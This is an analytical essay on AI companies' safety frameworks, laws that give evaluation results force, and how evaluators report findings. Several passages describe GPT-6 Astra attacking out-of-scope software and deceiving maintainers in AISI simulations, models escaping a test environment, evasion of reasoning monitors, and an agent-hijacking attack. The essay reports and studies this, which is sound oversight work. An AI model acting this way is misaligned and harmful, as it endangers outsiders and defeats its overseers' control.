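OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a capability "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block decisions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

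Anthropic's thresholds vary in precision, and the one for automated research is fairly specific. A model reaches it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. But even a specific threshold can be hard to test. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgment than it would like.

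Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, comes closest to the margin described above. The company sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous levels. When a model reaches one, staff assess how near it is to the dangerous level and only then decide on a response plan, which may include pausing release or development.

In all three frameworks, the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if an outside evaluator disagrees. An evaluator negotiating access could leave the final decision with the company but ask for a stronger term. If the evaluator's result was above the threshold, the company would have to either act as though the model had crossed it or publish its reasons for disagreeing within a fixed time.

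### What recent revisions tightened and loosened

Anthropic made the largest recent change. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

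Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development, and the careful company may then lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious because the public is exposed to every company's models. But almost any company could use it to excuse almost any release, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation hasn't yet arisen.

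Other changes made Anthropic easier to check. It now publishes risk reports, which weigh the dangers of its models against their benefits, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it feared that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

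OpenAI had added a similar clause about rivals in April 2025. It can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. If several companies write such clauses, each can lower its safeguards a little in response to the others. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival only slows this down.

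Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

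The lowest marks are directly relevant to if-then commitments. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. But Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the standard they used, and other assessors might weight the criteria differently. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can predict from the frameworks than of how safely the companies behave.

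### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, which makes it the best test so far of a company's if-then commitment. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

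After a few days of internal testing, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

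Astra's 100% score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks was weaker evidence, because some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from its training data. OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed too recently to be in that data, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is also unclear whether two laboratory targets count as "many" systems. OpenAI could have cited these limits as reasons to avoid the higher rating, but it gave itself that rating anyway.

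Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" after a Critical rating until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had listed example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Its staff therefore had to work out the response in the weeks after the alarm.

OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of new security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, said that many Astra workloads were still waiting and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating and announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. The halt tied to a Critical rating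 never clearly came into force, because OpenAI first treated the rating as uncertain and then the conditions for lifting the halt as met.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it monitored the model's use of tools for signs of unauthorized action. Four private companies failed to find a serious jailbreak, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the systems that read its reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, but the public has only a summary of that report.

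The episode is good evidence that a framework can slow a company down, though it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the test result. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of that incident, and the two sets of security work overlapped. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. The delay was also short, and a company willing to lose a month of sales to keep a promise might not be willing to lose a year of sales.

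An outside result had no clear place in this process. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct, since the tests differed. However, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds all concern what a model can do, so a finding that it misbehaves more often cannot show that it has crossed one.

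### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Leicht warns that people get used to doing nothing about alarming results. He also describes a dilemma for evaluators. If their results show serious danger now, they should be demanding that companies stop, and it is a scandal that nobody does. If the results only show where the technology is heading, today's releases are acceptable and the dramatic publicity is a mistake. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, believed the second was true. He concludes that testing more models could do harm if nobody acts on the results.

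Leicht gives no measurements of how officials' reactions have changed, and OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a company can still take an alarm seriously after years of worrying system cards. The dilemma is also too strict, because a result can justify more security or another round of testing without justifying a halt. An if-then commitment makes these intermediate responses explicit. Evaluators can report a result as below the alarm, above the alarm or over the limit, and readers know which response each one requires.

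If models routinely exceed a threshold, officials learn nothing new when another one does. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for High biological capability, and OpenAI may retire two of those tests because models now do so well on them. OpenAI has also introduced harder tests for the Critical level, but finds it difficult to set thresholds for them. For three of these tests, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An evaluator should propose the next threshold before models exceed the current one, and record what the company did each time a model exceeded a threshold.

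### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover what a model does before then. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. For models at the High level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which might not include test runs. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't been monitoring all internal runs in which models used tools. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those in its own laboratory, would have prevented the break-in.

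The gap grows if companies stop releasing their strongest models. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A commitment to test before release would not apply to models that are never released, even if they did much of the company's work.

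OpenAI has moved some of its triggers earlier. A model of Astra's class must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and their use is restricted at first. OpenAI also monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better if-then commitment than the one in the framework, because it specifies who is responsible, how long they have and what they should do if they are still unsure. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored work uses.

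Anthropic's framework also covers internal use, with a threshold for misaligned AI systems that have access to sensitive work. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can automate much of AI research.

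Outside evaluators can't ask to test an internal model they don't know about. A commitment that covers internal use should therefore require the company to tell a named evaluator when staff or agents first use a more capable model, and again before giving that model wider access to company systems.

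## Making evaluation results count in law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own safety frameworks. Companies can't rewrite a law that way, and a law also binds rivals that made no voluntary commitments. But legislators can require evaluations without giving the results any effect on what a company may do.

### Five things a law can do with a result

If a new model breaks into a simulated bank in 8 of 50 test attempts, the weakest kind of law requires the company to publish that figure. Customers and journalists can react, but the company can still release the model immediately. A reporting law requires the company to send the result to a government agency, along with details that would be dangerous to publish. Officials can then warn banks, even if they have no power over the model.

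An audit law requires an outside auditor, who might repeat the attack or might only check that the company followed its own written procedures. A company can pass the second kind of audit even if its model is dangerous.

Stronger laws limit what the company may do next. One law might require the company to add filters against hacking before it releases a model to the public, if the model succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. The strongest laws would let an agency stop the release, or even the training, until the company had dealt with the danger.

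Legislators need more confidence in a test as they move up this scale. A misleading score in a public report is embarrassing, but a company that loses months of sales because of such a score will probably go to court.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on particular bills but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

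Bommasani and colleagues argued that legislators have trouble telling which rules would help because AI companies disclose little about their safety practices or their testing before release. Disclosure requirements would fill some of the gaps, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators would make false statements riskier. The researchers didn't want legislators to wait for a disaster, and they counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. Because the science of AI evaluation is immature, they also favoured policies that generate more evidence.

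This is a good argument for starting with publication and reporting, because after a few years of published results, legislators should have a better idea of which tests deserve legal force. It is a weaker argument for never going further, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that early policy choices can be hard to undo.

### What the current laws require

The EU and three American states have laws on the most advanced models. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train a model, to decide which models the laws cover.

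| Law | Who it covers | What they must test | Who tests | What follows a bad result | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Systemic risks, before release and throughout the model's life | The company and, under the Code, usually an outside evaluator; the EU's AI Office may test too | The company adds safeguards and reassesses; the European Commission can require safeguards, restriction or recall | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
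| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by methods the company chooses | The company, which must disclose any outside evaluators' role | Whatever the company's own framework promises | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue line | Much as in California | The company | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
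| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | The company; an outside auditor checks its compliance | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits January 2028 |

California and New York require only publishing and reporting. As in Illinois, developers must publish a safety framework, issue reports on their models and tell the state about serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies choose the tests and decide what counts as a bad result.

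These laws still give if-then commitments some force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But this also encourages companies to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. A company can also keep one framework for the law and another for its own decisions. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

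Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the auditors check whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. A developer that has promised only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The audit should at least show whether the developer ran the tests it described.

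Only the Illinois attorney general can seek the state's fines, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a fine of that size alone gives it little reason to delay a launch, though bad publicity might give it more.

### How far the EU can go

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Companies can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, each company defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It runs a full assessment before releasing a model. If it finds the risk unacceptable,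 it must add safeguards and assess the model again. However, the company itself defines the tiers and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires an outside evaluator, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company doesn't need one if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could excuse many companies, because few groups have the skills to do these evaluations.

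The evaluator must get "adequate access", for example to the model's internal activity, the probabilities behind its answers, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues describe, and far more than some evaluators have had in practice. But because these are only examples, a company can argue that a particular test needs less access.

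The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, its AI Office can test a model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, by a set date and fine a company that refuses.

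Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can require safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Of the four laws, only the EU's lets a government act against a model because of a test result. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before a release, and a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission also has to substantiate its concern, so a model would probably stay on sale after an inconclusive test.

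The AI Office plans to start with talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and use its formal powers if talks aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talks could get a flaw fixed faster than a legal order would, but they could also go on for a long time while the model stays on the market, and outsiders may not know which is happening.

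The office also needs people who can run the tests. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They cited Britain's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as an example of good recruitment.

### What governments promised in Paris

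In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a narrower agreement led by France, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports.

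The Paris Call isn't binding. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the companies promised to permit "some independent testing" and that nobody has explained how to enforce the promise. Google and Meta didn't sign. The standard formats could still help regulators, who can't easily compare two models when each company reports different tests in a different way.

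### Amodei's outline for a federal law

President Trump's executive order on AI left testing voluntary, but senators have proposed going further. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in law, but Congress didn't pass it. A statute could have protected the institute's right to publish. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Companies that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day.

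Some of the companies now want compulsory rules too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer sufficient. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes its five rules:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
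- Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't kept up.

The last rule is at the top of the scale. The waiting period is different because it would apply whatever the tests showed. That helps when evaluators don't fully trust their tests, and the wait would also give them more time. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

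Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the rules. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

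### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues in an Axios column that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) that large companies can afford the fixed costs of testing, but businesses that make many small custom models can't.

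This objection would be strong against a law that covered everyone, but it is weaker against rules like Illinois's, which require audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting small developers carries its own risk, however, because people can strip the safeguards from small downloadable models.

Sacks also doubts that the evaluators are independent. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that after Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should work inside AI companies, Sacks replied that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But a law shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of METR. If a public body assigned and paid the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, Anthropic couldn't choose a friendly one.

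He objects to the delay, because new models would have to queue for approval as drivers do at an American licensing office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the idea "a DMV for AI" and saying that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes years to approve products. But when an American drug company applies to test a new drug on people, it can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An AI law could work the same way, so that an agency that missed the deadline would lose its chance to object.

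Other critics think the outline is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could carry on as before with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

The worry about official approval is well founded. Legislators can reduce the problem by having the agency state only that it doesn't object, and by keeping companies liable, as Amodei proposes. But some customers will still treat a lack of objection as a guarantee.

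### Tests go out of date faster than statutes

Suppose a legislature had decided in early 2023 that any model able to complete half of a set of one-hour hacking tasks needed special safeguards. According to AISI's figures, models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. The threshold would still make sense if the ability to complete one-hour tasks still indicated a real danger. But if defenders had adapted, the law would put the same restrictions on every new model. Companies might also have trained their models on the tasks, deliberately or not.

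Compute thresholds are easier to write into law because a company can estimate before training begins how much compute a model will need, but they also go out of date. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold within a few years. Even though the American threshold is ten times higher, analysts expect about 30 models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend letting officials change the threshold or replace compute with another measure.

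The usual solution is for the statute to name the harm and the consequence, and for a technical body to choose the tests. The EU did something like this with its Code, which independent experts drafted in nine months with advice from companies and civil society. The experts suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That may be often enough for rules about procedure, but not for tests. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold between reviews.

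Delegation can also hide political choices. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers treat AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. Experts normally agree on a standard through a recognised body, but the company selling an AI model often helps design the tests, and its engineers may be deciding what counts as fair or safe without any expertise in the subject. Legislators can limit this by deciding themselves which harms matter and delegating only the measurement to the technical body.

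The technical body must also be able to resist pressure. In 2026, CAISI lost a director after four days and reportedly had to stop publishing reports on leading models. This suggests that an American law should protect the director's appointment and the agency's right to publish. The law should also state explicitly that the agency may set thresholds. Otherwise, a company could challenge each new test, because since 2024 American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

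### A drafting checklist

A law that makes evaluation results binding needs eight clauses. The rules in the middle column are suggestions, and the time limits are especially debatable.

| Clause | A rule that could work | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testing starts when a model passes a compute or capability threshold, including for internal use | A rule that begins at release misses models that stay inside the company |
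| Choice of evaluator | A public body assigns one from a qualified list and pays from a fund that developers support | Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly under a similar system |
| Access | Whatever the assigned test requires, with daily fines for refusal | "Adequate access" leaves room for argument |
| Time limit | 20 business days to test and 10 for the agency to decide; if it misses the deadline, the company may proceed | Evaluators get enough time and companies avoid an endless queue |
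| Publication | Results appear within 30 days, and the agency decides what to remove | The company can't bury a bad result |
| Consequence | Above the limit, the company restricts the model until its safeguards pass a second test | The company knows the price in advance and how to lift the restriction |
| Appeal | Independent experts rule within 10 business days, then a court may review; the restriction stays meanwhile | The regulator can also be wrong |
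| Updating | The agency reviews tests every six months, and the old test applies until a new one replaces it | A late review doesn't leave the law without a threshold |

The appeal clause addresses one of the better complaints about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about the officials who would have the power to stop it. A quick review by experts would help, as long as the agency doesn't choose them. Keeping the restriction in place during the appeal is harsh on a company that turns out to be right, but if the company could release a downloadable model in the meantime, the agency couldn't undo the release by winning the case.

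Drafters also have to decide who has the burden of proof when a result could be due to chance. In the bank example, the model succeeded in 8 of 50 attempts, or 16%, and the legal limit was 10%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The agency can't prove that the rate is above 10%, and the company can't prove that it is below 10%, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses.

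More testing would settle this dispute. If the model succeeded at the same rate in 200 attempts, the plausible range would be about 12% to 22%, entirely above the limit. But the evaluator may not have the time or money for 200 attempts, and a rate closer to 10% would need many more. The consequence clause should therefore state who has to prove what, and which restrictions apply to the model while the answer is unclear.

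## Reporting results and persuading officials, companies and the public

Most test results reach people who aren't bound by any law or promise to act on them. The evaluator has to persuade them, and officials, engineers and newspaper readers need different things from the same result. AISI's test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders' software is a good example, because the finding is striking, the test conditions matter a lot, and people drew opposite conclusions from it.

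### What AISI tested and found

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that AISI researchers built after agents in one of its hacking tests attacked real people in July 2026. They wanted to see whether other models would do the same. The tested model had to break into a particular computer, and its instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of failed attempts the model had supposedly made earlier. Another AI model simulated the computers, websites and people that the tested model dealt with, so nothing real was at risk.

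The researchers told a model what kinds of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour, had it write 100 scenarios, and ran each scenario five times. In a typical attack, Astra noticed that some of the target's software came from a public project. It wrote malicious code, created a fake identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set of scenarios, never did. These figures include runs in which the simulated maintainer blocked the code. They might have been higher in a longer test, because models sometimes ran out of time while stuck on an earlier step, such as proving to a website that they were human.

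The figures don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because AISI chose difficult situations and switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking such attacks. Astra also often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the behaviour but still find it concerning. Astra attacked some targets it had described as probably real, and some of the flaws it saw in the simulation didn't exist. For example, it decided that a 64-character string was fake because it counted only 63 characters.

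Comparing the test with an earlier version suggests that Astra sometimes attacked without recognizing the simulation, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported that AISI had seen attacks in 60 of 499 runs of the earlier version, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate rose to 29%. The rate should have fallen if Astra attacked only when it saw through the simulation. But one of AISI's changes also gave the simulations more turns, which may have let more attacks reach the last step.

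In the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers clarified the instructions by adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

### How the press reported it

The title of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) includes the most important condition, that the attacks happened in simulations. The Next Web kept this condition in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Help Net Security left it out of the headline of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), although the article explained the simulation in its second paragraph. "Despite being told not to" also fits the 4 runs in 49 much better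 than the 29.2% in the article, which came from runs with the vaguer instructions.

Reporters also connected the result to OpenAI's later decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye attributed that decision to OpenAI's internal tests and presented AISI's result as a separate cause for concern. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* described the attacks and the limits of the safeguards, then said OpenAI had suspended the launch for exactly this reason. Someone who read only the Italian article could easily think AISI's result led to the decision, which OpenAI apparently made on other evidence.

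Evaluators can't control how journalists report their results. Journalists often copy one sentence and cut the next, so the sentence that gives a number should also state the main condition that applies to it.

### One page for an official

In the talk on RAND's methods, Wei warned that a busy official may spend a minute on a one-page summary. Wei advised connecting the score to a concrete account of how harm could happen, a threshold for acceptable risk and a policy tool the official can use. The page should also show the trend over several models. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so an official who compares only the latest two can miss a large overall increase.

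Wei doesn't mention it, but it also makes sense to begin with the decision the evaluator wants, so that an official who stops after two lines at least knows what it is. The report should then be addressed to someone who can make that decision. For the Astra result, a good choice would be whoever sets the security rules for AI tools in government departments, because that person can act without a new law. AISI didn't publish the recommendation below, but it did say that isolation and monitoring were becoming more important.

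> Departments should not give GPT-6 Astra open internet access unless someone is monitoring it and can stop it. You can require this in the security rules for AI tools. In our simulations, when Astra got stuck on a permitted hacking task, it often tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by outsiders. If an agent working for a department did this, it could damage every hospital or business that uses the software. Astra tried this in 29% of runs, compared with 6% and 0% for two earlier OpenAI models. The government has no agreed limit for this behaviour, so we suggest applying the same rule to any model that does it in more than 1% of runs. We chose situations likely to cause trouble and switched off OpenAI's filters, so we expect lower rates in normal use. Astra may also have suspected that the tests weren't real. In the worst scenarios, stating exactly what Astra could attack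 cut the rate from 52% to 8%, so departments should do this too.

The 1% limit is invented, and finding a real one would take some work. OpenAI's published thresholds don't help because they cover only capabilities. An official might reasonably reject the proposed limit, but she would then have to say what rate she would accept.

The page leaves out how AISI wrote the scenarios, which model played the maintainer and how often Astra reasoned about its permissions. The official's technical adviser will want these details and can find them in the full paper. But the caveats have to stay on the page. If the official repeats the 29% in public and a journalist then tells her it came from a simulation with the filters off, she may not trust the evaluator's next page.

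### A report that engineers can use

A company's engineers already know why an attack on outsiders would be bad, but they need to see the fault happen on their own machines. A useful report therefore goes privately to the team that can fix the fault, with the exact model version, settings and inputs, complete records of some runs, a severity rating, a deadline and a plan for retesting.

How severe a flaw seems often depends on how far the evaluator has taken the attack. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a trick that takes control of the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and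 would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. If the testers had reported only the two flaws, engineers might have given them low priority.

The Astra report should go to the people who train the model to stay within its instructions, because a better filter would block the attack without removing the model's tendency. The report might read as follows (the deadlines and numbers of scenarios are invented).

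> When a permitted hacking task stalls, Astra attacks people and software outside the permitted network. It sometimes treats an automated "please proceed" message as permission. We rate the severity as high because the victims would be outsiders, and agents built on other companies' models have already done this to real people. You can reproduce this by running the 80 attached scenarios five times each, with maximum reasoning, cyber filters off and a limit of 200 turns. We enclose our grading instructions and every transcript, including those in which Astra noticed a mistake in our simulation. Please tell us within 14 days whether you can reproduce this, and within 45 days what you will change. We will then retest the new version on these scenarios and on 20 others that we have kept back. We plan to publish a summary after 90 days whether or not there is a fix.

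The evaluator gives the company 80 scenarios and keeps 20 back, because the company may train the next version on the ones it receives. The model could then pass on those 80 while behaving as before in new situations. The evaluator runs the 20 withheld scenarios five times each, for a total of 100 runs. If the new version attacks nobody in any of them, the true rate of attacks in such situations is probably below about 3%, which is 3 divided by the number of runs. The real limit is somewhat higher, because five runs of one scenario provide less information than runs of five different scenarios.

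In software security, researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and publish later, commonly setting a deadline of 90 days. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have studied how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. One difficulty is that changing a model's tendencies may mean training it again, while a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon.

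### A statement for the public

Members of the public can decide how far to trust a model and what to ask of their representatives, though they can't fix the model or write the rules for it. They need to be told the finding together with the conditions under which it holds, in words they would use themselves.

> In simulated hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outsiders' software in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model. No real systems were involved. We chose situations likely to cause trouble and switched off OpenAI's filters, so these rates don't show how often it would happen in everyday use. The model may also have suspected that it was in a simulation.

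The statement leaves out the word "unsanctioned" because many readers would think it meant trade sanctions. It also leaves out Astra's written plans for deceiving maintainers, though AISI published some excerpts. These plans make the behaviour vivid, but they can also lead readers to imagine a scheming person, and researchers don't know how well a model's written reasoning reflects the causes of its behaviour.

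### Why readers see opposite things in one result

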